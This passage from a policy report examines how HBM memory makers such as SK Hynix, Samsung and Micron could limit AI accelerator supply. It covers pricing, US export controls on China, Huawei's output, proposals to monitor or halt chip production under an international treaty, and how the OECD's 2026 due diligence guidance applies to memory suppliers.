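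If every accelerator changed in this way, the saving would offset the loss of a third of the world's HBM, which is about Samsung's share. If SK Hynix withdrew, the same saving would cut the time needed to restore accelerator production from 1.9 years to about eight months, at 40 per cent annual growth. But some of this saving may be unavailable in an emergency, because Nvidia is already starting to use it to cope with the existing shortage.

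Even this response takes months. Samsung and SK Hynix were aiming for volume shipments of the shorter stacks in the second quarter of 2027, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*. An accelerator with less memory also holds a smaller part of a large model and fewer users' conversations. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, thinks cloud companies and developers may have to reconsider how many accelerators they need. Nvidia has reportedly tested versions of its next accelerator, Rubin Ultra, with as little as 192 GB, after showing one with 1 TB. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, one customer was not very worried and cared more about its long-term relationship with Nvidia.

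Custom memory would have the opposite effect. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, argues in The Star's *AI breaking the memory chip business model* that such products could lock a memory maker and its customer together for years.

### HBM or ordinary DRAM

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers. A Samsung executive, Kim Taewoo, expects HBM to take nearly 30 per cent of the industry's DRAM wafers in 2027, up from about 20 per cent. If the total stayed the same, the wafers left for ordinary DRAM would fall by about an eighth.

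For a long time, HBM was more profitable than ordinary DRAM. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E sold for more than four times as much as DDR5, according to TrendForce (2025). Since HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, a wafer of HBM brought in roughly a third more revenue, before the cost of stacking. Then ordinary DRAM prices rose sharply, while HBM prices, which makers and customers usually settle once a year, did not keep up. TrendForce (2026) calculated that by the first quarter of 2026, a wafer used for DDR5 server memory brought in more revenue than one used for HBM.

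The gap seems to have widened since. Samsung's total DRAM revenue in the third quarter was $72.8 billion, according to 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. On Bernstein's estimate, HBM provided about 12 per cent of that, although it used about 26 to 28 per cent of Samsung's wafers. An HBM wafer therefore earned less than half as much as one used for other memory. The comparison is rough because it combines estimates from several sources and some of the HBM wafers may not have become finished products by September, but the difference is too large for small errors to explain.

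Consumers pay for part of this competition. In January, analysts expected the price per bit of Samsung's ordinary DRAM to rise by 116 per cent in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). The rise was larger, and in the first nine months of the year Samsung's memory sold for about 3.7 times its average 2025 price. Gartner forecast in February that PC prices would rise by 17 per cent in 2026, and that shipments would fall by 10.4 per cent for PCs and 8.4 per cent for smartphones. It expected buyers of the cheapest computers to suffer most, and consumers to keep their PCs 20 per cent longer. Apple has reportedly lobbied the US government to let it use CXMT's memory.

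HBM is only one cause of the shortage, because AI data centres also buy large amounts of ordinary DRAM. Each processor socket in a Vera Rubin rack has 1.5 TB of it, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). If SK Hynix used all its HBM wafers for ordinary DRAM, the world's ordinary supply might rise by about an eighth, but cloud companies would buy much of the increase. Phone and PC buyers would probably gain something from a refusal, but less than the full increase in supply.

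### How free the makers are to choose

A memory maker's claim that it cannot afford to give up HBM would be hard to believe at the prices of late 2026, because ordinary DRAM was earning more per wafer. SK Hynix moved some capacity out of HBM4 that year. Korean reports relayed by TrendForce gave different reasons, including better margins on ordinary DRAM and the delay to Nvidia's Rubin, while TrendForce's own analysts pointed to the qualification problem. All of these may have contributed. Nvidia still announced a larger partnership with SK Group in July, so SK Hynix did not lose its most important HBM customer by reducing HBM output.

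Leaving the HBM market may soon mean giving up more revenue. TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to increase by 121 per cent in 2027, according to The Tribune's *Samsung's HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026). A maker that left completely would also lose engineers, customers' trust and its place in the next generation of HBM, which it might badly need when the boom in ordinary DRAM ends. SK Hynix could reduce its HBM output for a few quarters without losing any of these.

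Contracts limit this freedom further. Samsung has effectively sold out its HBM for 2027, and SK Hynix has long-term agreements. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits* describes price floors, advance payments and penalties as ways to hold customers to such agreements. Both companies say volumes and delivery dates can change with customer demand and business conditions. Neither publishes the terms, so it is unclear whether a supplier could reduce deliveries over safety concerns. A company that stopped deliveries would risk lawsuits and might have to return advance payments it had already spent on factories.

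A maker that negotiates most of its HBM sales each year can refuse to sell or ask for safety terms during those talks without breaking a promise. Talks on HBM4 for 2027, for example, began in the second quarter of 2026 and were close to finishing in October.

Competition law treats a refusal by one maker differently from a refusal by all three. A company acting alone can generally choose its customers, but a dominant one has less freedom, especially in the European Union, where it may have to justify cutting off an existing buyer. No court seems to have decided whether concern about AI risk would be enough.

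If SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron withheld HBM together, nobody could replace them for years. But cartel law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to restrict supply, and good motives are rarely a defence. Antitrust law can reach memory makers. Micron is American, and Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices. Akimitsu's argument that antitrust law cannot reach the most concentrated suppliers to AI, because they are in foreign or state hands, is therefore too sweeping for memory. Without a government's order or permission, each maker would probably have to act alone, and the other two could then gradually take over its customers.

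## Withholding memory: US controls on China and proposals to halt chip production

A government can order every HBM maker to withhold supply at once, whereas the makers would risk prosecution as a cartel if they agreed to do so themselves. The United States did this in December 2024, when it restricted sales of HBM to China. The rule left Huawei, China's leading designer of accelerators, so short of memory that about half of its accelerators in 2026 probably use no HBM. The makers could sell the same memory to other customers, so the rule did not reduce the world's supply. Some AI safety researchers want governments to go further and monitor HBM production and advanced packaging everywhere, with the power to halt both.

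### The rule of December 2024

The restriction is part of *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the US Commerce Department. The rule covers memory with a "bandwidth density" (a stack's bandwidth divided by its area) above 2 GB a second per square millimetre. All the HBM then in production exceeded this threshold. The bureau chose density over bandwidth alone because a chip designer could have got around a bandwidth limit by using more, smaller stacks.

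The threshold separates HBM from ordinary memory by a wide margin. An HBM4 stack that delivers 2 TB a second would have to occupy at least 1,000 square millimetres to fall outside the rule, more than the area of the H100's logic die. For the rule to apply to a DDR5 module that delivers 51 GB a second, the module would have to be smaller than 26 square millimetres.

Most HBM comes from South Korea, so a rule limited to American goods would have achieved little. But the United States also claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or tools. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that an existing rule of this kind began to cover foreign-made HBM when the Commerce Department added HBM to its list of controlled chips. SK Hynix and Samsung therefore need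 a US licence to send HBM to China, as Micron does. The department refuses by default unless the recipient belongs to a company based outside China and the other countries under a US arms embargo.

The rule has several exemptions. It does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor, because separate controls apply to finished accelerators. Companies from the United States and allied countries may send less advanced HBM to packaging plants in China, if the plants are owned and run by companies from those countries. The senders must track the stacks they send and get back, and report any unexplained difference. A temporary licence gives some foreign companies until 31 December 2026 to adjust, provided that any finished AI hardware is for use outside China.

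In explaining the controls, the bureau called HBM "critical to both AI training and inference at scale". It said that advanced AI could support military operations, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. Its main concern was China, but non-experts anywhere could pose the last of these dangers. From December 2024, the three makers had an official statement, though a brief and general one, linking their product to these dangers.

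### Why HBM came two years after accelerators

The United States first restricted exports of accelerators and advanced chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 and tightened those controls a year later, but neither round restricted HBM stacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security has partly acknowledged the gap, saying that the definition of advanced memory it used to decide which Chinese factories could not receive certain equipment "did not capture HBM". That definition was based on the spacing of features on the chip, so a factory could fit more memory into the same area by redesigning the memory cells or stacking the dies without triggering the restrictions. The 2024 rule replaced it with limits on the size of each cell and on the amount of memory per square millimetre.

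The 2022 controls already applied to advanced DRAM factories, and by blocking accelerators they also blocked the HBM inside them. HBM sold separately became more important as Chinese companies made more of their own accelerators, and the bureau cites China's reliance on imported HBM for these chips as a reason for the new rule. Diplomacy may also explain some of the delay. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) reports that US officials had been signalling for nine months that controls on HBM were coming.

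The delay suggests that officials thought about processors first and were slow to see the memory stack as a separate means of control. It doesn't show that nobody understood what HBM was for, since SK Hynix and Samsung knew who was buying their stacks throughout those two years.

### The stockpile

The long warning gave China time to stockpile HBM. The rule took effect on 2 December, but companies did not have to comply with its HBM provisions until 31 December, and Samsung shipped most of China's emergency purchases in those weeks. Grunewald and Akula, who favour tighter controls, think the 7 million stacks it reportedly sold were worth more than $1 billion. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, which relays SemiAnalysis's figures, puts China's total stockpile at 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator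 uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million accelerators.

Samsung probably lost more from the rule than its rivals did, because Chinese companies had been buying mostly from Samsung and it was still struggling to qualify its newest HBM with Nvidia. Its December sales seem to have been legal. But Samsung made them after the US government had published its reasons for thinking them dangerous, so the company evidently stopped because of the legal deadline rather than the danger.

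### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It worked out the total from the memory available to the company:

| Source of memory | Accelerators in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 | 50% |
| Remaining stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 29% |
| New HBM from CXMT and XMC, another Chinese chipmaker | 240,000 | 16% |
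| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 5% |

The mix is uncertain, but Epoch AI notes that the total is close to the 1.5 million that Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. SemiAnalysis had forecast that the stockpile would run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI expects it to last until 2026.

Half of these accelerators are 950PRs. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses something closer to phone memory than to HBM, based on its bandwidth and a picture in which the memory appears to be too far from the processor for HBM. The 950PR holds as much data as the 910C but reads it at half the speed. Huawei designed it for processing prompts, which is more often limited by arithmetic, and is keeping its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to writing answers. Huawei could still make accelerators without HBM, but they were slower and useful for fewer tasks.

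Buyers who cannot get HBM will look for ways to do without it, and some AI work can move to other memory with tolerable drawbacks, which matters for any plan to control AI through memory. Huawei's 950PR is no substitute for an Nvidia accelerator, but it makes up half of the company's output.

### CXMT's attempt to replace Korean memory

If one supplier refused to sell, the other two could fill the gap. But Chinese buyers lost all three legal suppliers at once, so their best hope was CXMT, the Chinese DRAM company.

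CXMT began with HBM similar to what Korean companies first sold in 2016, then decided to skip a generation and make HBM3. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reports that CXMT gave samples to Huawei and that analysts considered it three to four years behind the leaders. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* says CXMT planned to start mass production in 2026 and that three Chinese toolmakers were developing machines to assemble the stacks.

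The plan may have been delayed. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* relays a Korean report, based on unnamed industry sources, that CXMT was still testing its HBM3 and was unlikely to mass-produce it in 2026. If the report is right, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators with new Chinese HBM is probably too high.

Other forecasts for 2026 vary, partly because dies are easily confused with stacks. SemiAnalysis expected 2 million stacks from CXMT, enough for 250,000 accelerators at eight stacks each, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate. Grunewald and Akula expected Chinese companies to make about 7 million HBM "dies", and calculated that these would be enough for about 600,000 accelerators if 70 per cent of the packages worked. That is correct only if they meant stacks, because 7 million dies, in stacks of eight, would be enough for about 77,000 accelerators.

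Two years after losing its legal suppliers, China could therefore replace only a small part of what they had sold. This supports the view that HBM makers are very hard to replace if they all withdraw together. But CXMT was also short of the best tools, so a new supplier free to buy any machine might catch up sooner.

### Memory, logic and tools

Huawei's expected output of accelerators in 2026 has the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's has that of 23 million, or 26 times as much. Nvidia is expected to make about four times as many accelerators, each on average six to seven times as powerful.

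The shortage of HBM mainly limits how many accelerators Huawei can make. Each one is less powerful than Nvidia's mostly because of its logic dies, which more memory would not improve. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and its best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators.

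A shortage of HBM cuts Huawei's output roughly fourfold, on the following estimate. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025, and that 20,000 wafers a month, less than half of SMIC's advanced capacity, would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. If each wafer gives 60 working dies, a more cautious assumption, that would be enough for 7.2 million Ascend 950 accelerators a year, since each needs two dies. Each accelerator is about half as powerful as an H100, so together they would have about 16 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's output, compared with the 4 per cent that Epoch AI expects. On these assumptions, logic chips account for most of the remaining gap with Nvidia.

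Even that probably overstates what the HBM rule alone did. At 144 GB each, 7.2 million accelerators would need about 8.3 billion gigabits of HBM, slightly more than all the HBM4 that TrendForce expected SK Hynix and Samsung to ship in 2026. Without the rule, Huawei would have had to bid against Nvidia, Google and other buyers for already scarce memory, and it would have got only some of what it needed.

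The controls on tools also affect memory. Grunewald and Akula report that CXMT relies on machines from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan, and has probably stockpiled enough for HBM production through 2026 or 2027. After that, the tool controls may hold back CXMT just as it becomes Huawei's main source of HBM. The tool controls and the rule on stacks depend on each other. With unrestricted access to tools, CXMT would soon make the rule on stacks less important, and Huawei would not need CXMT if it could buy Korean stacks.

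By 2028, Huawei's weaker processors should limit its computing output nearly as much as its shortage of memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM that year as Chinese production could give Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of HBM should grow from nearly three times to nine. Together, the two gaps would leave Huawei with about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028. Epoch AI also finds that smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies made would raise this only to about 11 per cent.

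### The rule's status in late 2026

The rule still seems to be in force. In its forecast for 2026, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei can get foreign HBM only from old stock and smuggling, and the US government does not appear to have announced a repeal. In trade talks, China has asked for looser limits on HBM. According to The Decoder, it did not ask for lithography tools or access to TSMC, which suggests that it felt the shortage of memory more than others. It is unclear whether the bureau will extend the temporary licence that expires on 31 December.

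US policy around the rule has become less strict. CXMT has stayed off the Entity List, the main US export blacklist, although the bureau added 140 companies in December 2024. Grunewald and Akula attribute this to lobbying by Japan on behalf of Tokyo Electron, a toolmaker that earns 45 per cent of its revenue in China. The bureau reportedly considered adding CXMT in 2025, but seems to have dropped the idea during trade talks.

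The US government also decided to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, an accelerator with far more memory bandwidth than its Chinese rivals. So HBM can legally enter China inside an Nvidia product, but not as separate stacks for Huawei to put in its own. One aim of the H200 decision was to take customers from Huawei, and the HBM rule helps by keeping Huawei's products scarce. The rule has become at least partly a way to protect American chip companies. That makes it a poor model for a policy meant to slow AI everywhere, though it still shows that withholding memory can limit the supply of accelerators.

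### Proposals to monitor production everywhere

The US rule moves HBM from Chinese buyers to others. To limit frontier AI in every country, a government would have to stop HBM production or keep the memory from anyone who might misuse it. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, published a draft treaty for such a worldwide limit.

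*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly less than some leading models needed in 2025. Any group of accelerators with more computing power or more memory than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared data centre open to inspection. Five Nvidia B300s would exceed the memory threshold.

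Inspectors would track new accelerators from HBM and logic production through packaging, testing and assembly until they were installed in a declared data centre. SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron, TSMC and its packaging rivals would have to open their plants to inspectors and account for what they made. If inspectors could not monitor a plant adequately, it would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

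The coalition's council could also limit how many AI chips the world made each year, allowing enough to replace old ones and provide modest growth. Companies could normally sell AI chips within member countries, but would need the council's unanimous approval to sell the equipment for making them. Sales to other countries would usually be forbidden. The draft also restricts research on making better chips and chip components. This restriction would probably cover future generations of HBM, so the memory makers might have to give up much of their development work as well as some sales.

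In *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July by the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) considered whether governments could enforce such agreements. Six of the eight proposals they compared included tracking chip production, and two included production limits. They concluded that governments could keep new chips under control, and in the worst case halt production, because there are so few chip factories, packaging plants, HBM makers and lithography suppliers. Their requirements for suppliers are much the same as those in the MIRI draft, including that production should stop at any factory that governments cannot track.

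They considered only whether halting production was technically feasible, and left out legal, commercial and political obstacles. They show at most that governments could halt production, and leave open whether suppliers have a duty to stop on their own.

### Whether inspectors could track the memory

Monitoring is plausible because there are few plants. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend following chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, which are harder to find. They think governments could start physical inspections immediately, but most of the more advanced methods they describe need years of development. The US rule already requires some companies to keep similar tracking records when they send HBM to packaging plants in China, so the industry is familiar with that part of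 the task.

Small losses would be hard to detect. The common version of the H100 has five working stacks, so 16 H100s need only 80 stacks. Suppose a packaging plant receives a million stacks and reports that 1 per cent were faulty. If the true figure is 0.9 per cent, 1,000 good stacks are missing, enough for 200 H100s. Inspectors would need to examine the scrap itself as well as the accounts.

But diverted memory is useless without diverted processors and a plant to package them, so anyone cheating would have to deceive inspectors in several places. Sixteen H100s would also take about two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. A large diversion, or many small ones to the same buyer, would be more worrying, but inspectors would have a better chance of noticing those.

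Monitoring HBM may stay effective for longer than monitoring packaging. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors could recognise today's AI chips partly by their large amounts of HBM. Packaging is already spreading to Intel and other companies, and a future version of HBM may not need an interposer. But the 950PR shows that a company can make an accelerator that inspectors would miss if they looked only for HBM, so they would have to track logic dies too.

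### Chips that already exist

A halt in production would leave companies with the accelerators they already own. Koopmanschap and Barten think enforcement would fail first with these chips. They cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them, but had identified the data centres of only about 15 per cent. Its search covered only large sites, and governments could find more with their legal powers and intelligence services. Satellites can reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, but may miss smaller ones.

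Even a small share of the existing chips could train a large model. If 16 H100s need two years to carry out 10^24 operations, 10,000 would need little more than a day. A halt would therefore limit how fast AI computing could grow but would not stop frontier training unless governments also controlled the existing chips.

Better algorithms would weaken a halt further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued through a two-year halt, developers would end it able to do with the same accelerators what would have required nine times as many at the start. This is why the MIRI draft also restricts research, which many people would find much harder to accept than inspections of memory factories.

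A halt would have more effect the longer it lasted, because accelerators wear out or become obsolete within a few years. It would also slow any later attempt to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues say that if governments dismantled both the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still prefer monitored production, because they think the extra safety of a halt is not clearly worth losing the benefits of AI that is safe to use.

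### New suppliers and unwilling states

The concentration of production that makes monitoring possible might not last. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that tracking production would become much harder if more companies and countries made AI chips. He does not expect a simpler way of making them to emerge soon, and he thinks new production would still be easier to track than chips already in use.

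China's experience partly supports his warning. Chinese leaders had wanted an independent chip industry for decades, so CXMT would probably have tried to make HBM anyway, but the US rule gave it a large customer that could not legally buy from a better supplier. A treaty that excluded some countries would give their companies the same incentive, but those companies would face the same difficulties and would probably lack China's money, engineers and existing DRAM factories.

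Barnett also expects countries to stockpile chips if they see a ban coming. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM during the nine months in which the US signalled that controls were coming, and a treaty would probably take longer to negotiate. Governments could reduce the problem by registering HBM stocks before negotiations ended, but a country that intended to cheat would be the least likely to cooperate.

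Two South Korean companies are expected to ship almost 80 per cent of the world's HBM in 2026, but under the draft only the United States and China would at first have seats on the council. Scher and colleagues say the council could later admit countries with particular influence over AI, and South Korea would have a strong claim to a seat. Taiwan, where TSMC does most of its packaging, might take part without signing. It already accepts international nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States, although it is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

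The 2024 rule suggests that the United States could compel much of this without a treaty, because Korean and Taiwanese factories depend on American technology. But the United States had to compromise even on that narrower policy, exempting toolmakers in Japan and the Netherlands from parts of the rule because those countries had controls of their own. China would be harder to persuade. It has far fewer advanced accelerators than the United States, so it could see a halt at present levels as a way to make the American lead permanent. Scher and colleagues hope that a shared fear of extinction would outweigh this concern, but admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

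### Who would pay for a halt

The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing AI systems, and it makes exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. A complete halt to production would do more harm. Operators could not replace failed accelerators, so AI services would become slower or more expensive even if nobody trained a new model. Scientists who use HBM in supercomputers would also be harmed, unless governments reserved some production for them. Countries that own few accelerators would lose the chance to buy more.

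Buyers of phones and PCs would probably gain from a halt. If HBM takes 30 per cent of DRAM wafers in 2027, as Samsung's Kim Taewoo expects, moving all of them to ordinary memory would increase the wafers available for it by 43 per cent. Data centres would also buy less ordinary memory if they could not install new accelerators. Because memory makers could sell ordinary DRAM instead, a halt would hurt them less than the loss of HBM sales alone implies, at least while ordinary DRAM remained profitable. But prices could fall quickly, and companies that had built factories for AI customers might be left with excess capacity.

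## What the OECD's 2026 guidance asks of AI hardware suppliers

Many governments have asked AI hardware suppliers to consider the harm their customers might do, without making it a legal duty. In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which covers semiconductor manufacturers as well as AI developers and companies that use AI. According to an OECD blog post, all OECD member countries, the European Union and 17 partner governments back the guidance. A memory maker that followed it would find out how AI developers manage the dangers of their models and use whatever influence it has over those developers. It would stop selling to them only as a last resort.

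In the OECD's guidance, due diligence means finding out what harm a business might do to others, trying to prevent it and reporting on the results. The guidance defines risk as the likelihood of harm to people, society or the environment, whereas companies usually assess risks to themselves, as SK Hynix does in its prospectus.

The guidance explains how to apply the OECD's *Updated Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct* (2023), which companies are not legally required to follow. However, each participating government must run a National Contact Point, an office where anyone can bring a complaint against a company. The office can offer mediation and must issue a statement at the end of the case, but it cannot force the company to change.

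South Korea and the United States participate, so such complaints can be made about all three HBM makers. Taiwan is not an OECD member, but the Guidelines also apply to foreign companies operating in participating countries, and cover what those companies do elsewhere. Because TSMC has a factory in Arizona, someone could file a complaint about the company with the American office.

The OECD divides companies into those that supply inputs for AI, those that develop and run AI systems, and those that use them. The first group includes memory makers, cloud companies and Nvidia, as a seller of accelerators. The same kinds of questions therefore apply to SK Hynix as to better-known suppliers. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies also develop models, so they have further duties.

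### Cause, contribute and directly linked

What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved.

| Involvement | When it applies | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | Its own activities are enough to produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and remedy any already done |
| Contributes to the harm | Its activities produce the harm together with those of others, or substantially help or encourage someone else to cause it | Stop contributing, help to remedy the harm, and use its leverage to reduce what remains |
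| Is directly linked to the harm | A business partner causes the harm, which is connected to the company's products, services or operations | Use its leverage to get the partner to prevent or reduce the harm |

The OECD illustrates each with an invented company. Company V itself causes harm when it trains a model on its users' private data without properly telling them and the model leaks the data.

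Company X makes software that monitors workers and can flag frequent complaints about their employer. It sells the software to a company with a reported record of unlawful union busting, which then uses it to help decide whom to dismiss. Company X contributes to the harm because it designed a product likely to be misused, left out adequate safeguards and sold it to a customer with that record. In a variation, a university says it wants the same software for research, then secretly monitors its own staff. Company X does not contribute to the harm in that case, because neither the stated purpose nor the customer suggested a high risk.

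Company Y buys medical images to train a system that detects skin cancer. The seller's workers suffer psychological harm from labelling graphic pictures and get no support. Company Y is directly linked to this harm but does not contribute to it, at least at first. If it keeps buying and does nothing to improve the workers' situation, it may start contributing to the harm.

A memory maker could cause harm in its own factories, but it would not by itself cause a harm done with an AI model. It is less clear whether it would contribute to one. In its general due diligence guidance of 2018, the OECD says that creating the general conditions for a harm is not necessarily a contribution. The company's activity has to increase the risk substantially. It also matters whether the company could have foreseen the harm and whether it did anything to reduce the risk. For example, a retailer may contribute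 to excessive overtime if it restricts subcontracting and sets a delivery date that it knows a factory cannot normally meet.

An ordinary sale of HBM looks more like a direct link than a contribution. HBM is useful for almost any large model, so it is unlike software built to watch workers, and the seller rarely knows what a particular stack will be used for. But a sale could come closer to a contribution if the memory maker signed a large contract with a developer it knew had a poor safety record. The maker would then resemble Company X in its choice of customer, though still not in the design of its product.

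The OECD does not say whether a supplier assessing its role should consider what its rivals would have done. If they could quickly supply the same customer, one maker's sales might increase the risk very little. If this matters, SK Hynix would find it harder than Micron to call its role minor, because rivals would take much longer to replace its supply if it withdrew.

A company can be directly linked to harm without having a contract with whoever caused it. The OECD gives the example of a manufacturer whose product contains cobalt mined by children, even though it bought the cobalt through a trader and a smelter. The same reasoning applies to customers, because OECD Watch's *Commentary Ch. II Paragraph 17* counts organisations that buy or use a company's products among its business relationships. A memory maker can therefore be linked to harm done by a developer even if Nvidia and a cloud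 company stand between them. The maker is still expected to look for such harm, although the distance affects how much it can do about it.

Due diligence also covers harms that have not happened yet. The OECD tells companies to rank possible harms by severity and likelihood, and to monitor very severe ones even if they are unlikely. Its examples of high-risk uses include AI that makes it easier to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The OECD leaves each company to decide how likely such harms are, so someone who doubts that frontier AI is dangerous could accept the guidance and still conclude that a memory maker needs to do little.

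### Control points

A control point is a stage in a supply chain that offers unusual visibility or leverage over the rest. It typically has few companies, each with direct or indirect ties to many others. Regulators and auditors usually examine these companies already or soon will. The OECD lists semiconductor manufacturers as a possible example, along with foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build products on.

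HBM makers and TSMC's packaging business clearly meet the first condition but only partly meet the second. Export controls regulate where HBM can go but do not involve checking whether its makers ask developers about safety.

The advice on control points is for the companies that deal with them. A business with hundreds of partners can save effort by checking whether the few companies at a control point do proper due diligence. It can also write that expectation into its contracts or join an industry scheme that shares the results confidentially. For instance, a cloud company could require Nvidia to buy memory only from makers with a satisfactory due diligence process.

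Checking companies at control points works best for harms that occur early in a supply chain. In 2018, the OECD justified this approach partly by saying that these companies can see further up the chain than those selling to consumers. A smelter, for example, knows more than a phone maker about which mines supply the metal. A memory maker knows a good deal about its suppliers of chemicals and silicon, but the danger of an AI model arises at the other end of the chain, often years after the sale. A satisfactory check on SK Hynix would therefore be weaker evidence about AI models than a check on a smelter is about mines.

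The guidance does not give a company additional duties merely for being a control point. Such a company may still be expected to do more, because the 2018 guidance says companies should effectively use any leverage they have. A maker that customers cannot easily replace usually has more leverage than a seller of standard parts.

Being hard to replace also protects a supplier from pressure. The OECD acknowledges that customers may find it difficult or impossible to stop buying from semiconductor manufacturers. If a memory maker refused to do due diligence, Nvidia could complain, but in a shortage it would probably keep buying.

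### The exclusion of hardware supply chains

The OECD says its guidance does not cover "supply chains of hardware inputs", and gives mining and the manufacture of hardware components as examples. HBM is a hardware component, so on a broad reading its makers could seem to fall outside the guidance.

The narrower reading, that the exclusion covers how hardware is made but not what customers do with it, is much more likely to be right. The exclusion comes directly after a list of suppliers that includes semiconductor manufacturers, and it would be odd to include them and then immediately remove them. A note also refers readers to separate OECD documents on minerals and on electronics and vehicle manufacturing, which deal with harms that occur during extraction and manufacturing.

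A company would look to the other documents for advice if a chemical made workers at its HBM factory ill, but the AI guidance would apply if criminals attacked a hospital using a model trained on accelerators containing that HBM. Even on the broad reading, the 2023 Guidelines would ask a memory maker to address harm directly linked to its products.

The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, criticizes the exclusion on different grounds, arguing that due diligence makes little sense if it leaves out the places where the worst harm occurs. The OECD could reply that it covers those places elsewhere, but a company reading only the AI guidance would learn little about them.

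### A memory maker asked for a five-year contract

Suppose an AI developer is designing its own accelerator and asks a memory maker for 200,000 HBM stacks a year for five years. At eight stacks each, that is enough for 25,000 accelerators a year. Two developers have approached SK Hynix, so the situation is realistic. The OECD does not discuss a case like this, but its six steps would apply roughly as follows.

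As a first step, the maker should adopt a policy before the developer contacts it. It would decide which risks need closer study, put a senior manager in charge, give the board oversight and tell customers what it expects of them. The OECD also suggests including responsible conduct in staff incentives. Otherwise, a sales manager who earns a bonus for closing the contract has a reason not to look closely at the customer.

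For the second step, identifying risks, the maker would begin by learning what kinds of models the developer builds. If these appear high-risk, the OECD says a supplier should approach the developer directly and ask about its due diligence. The maker could ask:

- which safety standards or public commitments the developer has adopted
- which serious dangers it has found in its models, and how it decides which to deal with first
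- what it is doing about them, by what date, and how it will know whether the measures work
- what it would do for people its models had harmed.

If the developer refuses to answer because the information is commercially sensitive, the OECD suggests a confidentiality agreement or disclosure through a trusted industry body. In the meantime, the maker can consult academic studies, reports by campaign groups and published ratings of AI companies' safety. It does not need to be able to evaluate a model itself, because it can tell whether the developer has had outside experts test its models.

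The third step is to prevent or reduce harm, and the contract matters most at this step. For products already sold, the OECD suggests that a supplier could withhold services such as updates or customer support. This would rarely work for HBM, which needs little support from its maker once it is inside an accelerator. After two years, the maker would have little influence over the 400,000 stacks the developer had already received, but another 600,000 would still be on order.

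The maker would therefore want the right to pause later deliveries. The contract could require the developer to keep its published safety commitments, report serious incidents promptly and answer the questions again before each year's delivery. If the developer broke these terms, the maker could suspend the next shipment until the developer fixed the problem. The maker could also reward good conduct with a larger share of future supply, since the OECD mentions linking long-term contracts and future orders to performance.

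A right to suspend is little use to the maker if using it would ruin the company. The developer might have paid in advance for a factory, or ordered stacks with a custom base die that no one else could use, so the contract would need to set out who bears those costs. If the maker had signed without such terms and later concluded that it was contributing to harm, the OECD recommends that it draw up a plan to end its contribution and consider explaining the difficulty publicly.

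The last three steps would continue for the life of the contract. The maker would track whether the developer did what it had promised, which matters because the models built later in the contract do not exist when it is signed. The maker would also publish its policies, the main risks it had found and what it was doing about them, leaving out commercial secrets. If it had contributed to actual harm, it would help to put that right, and if it was only linked to the harm, it would press the developer to do so.

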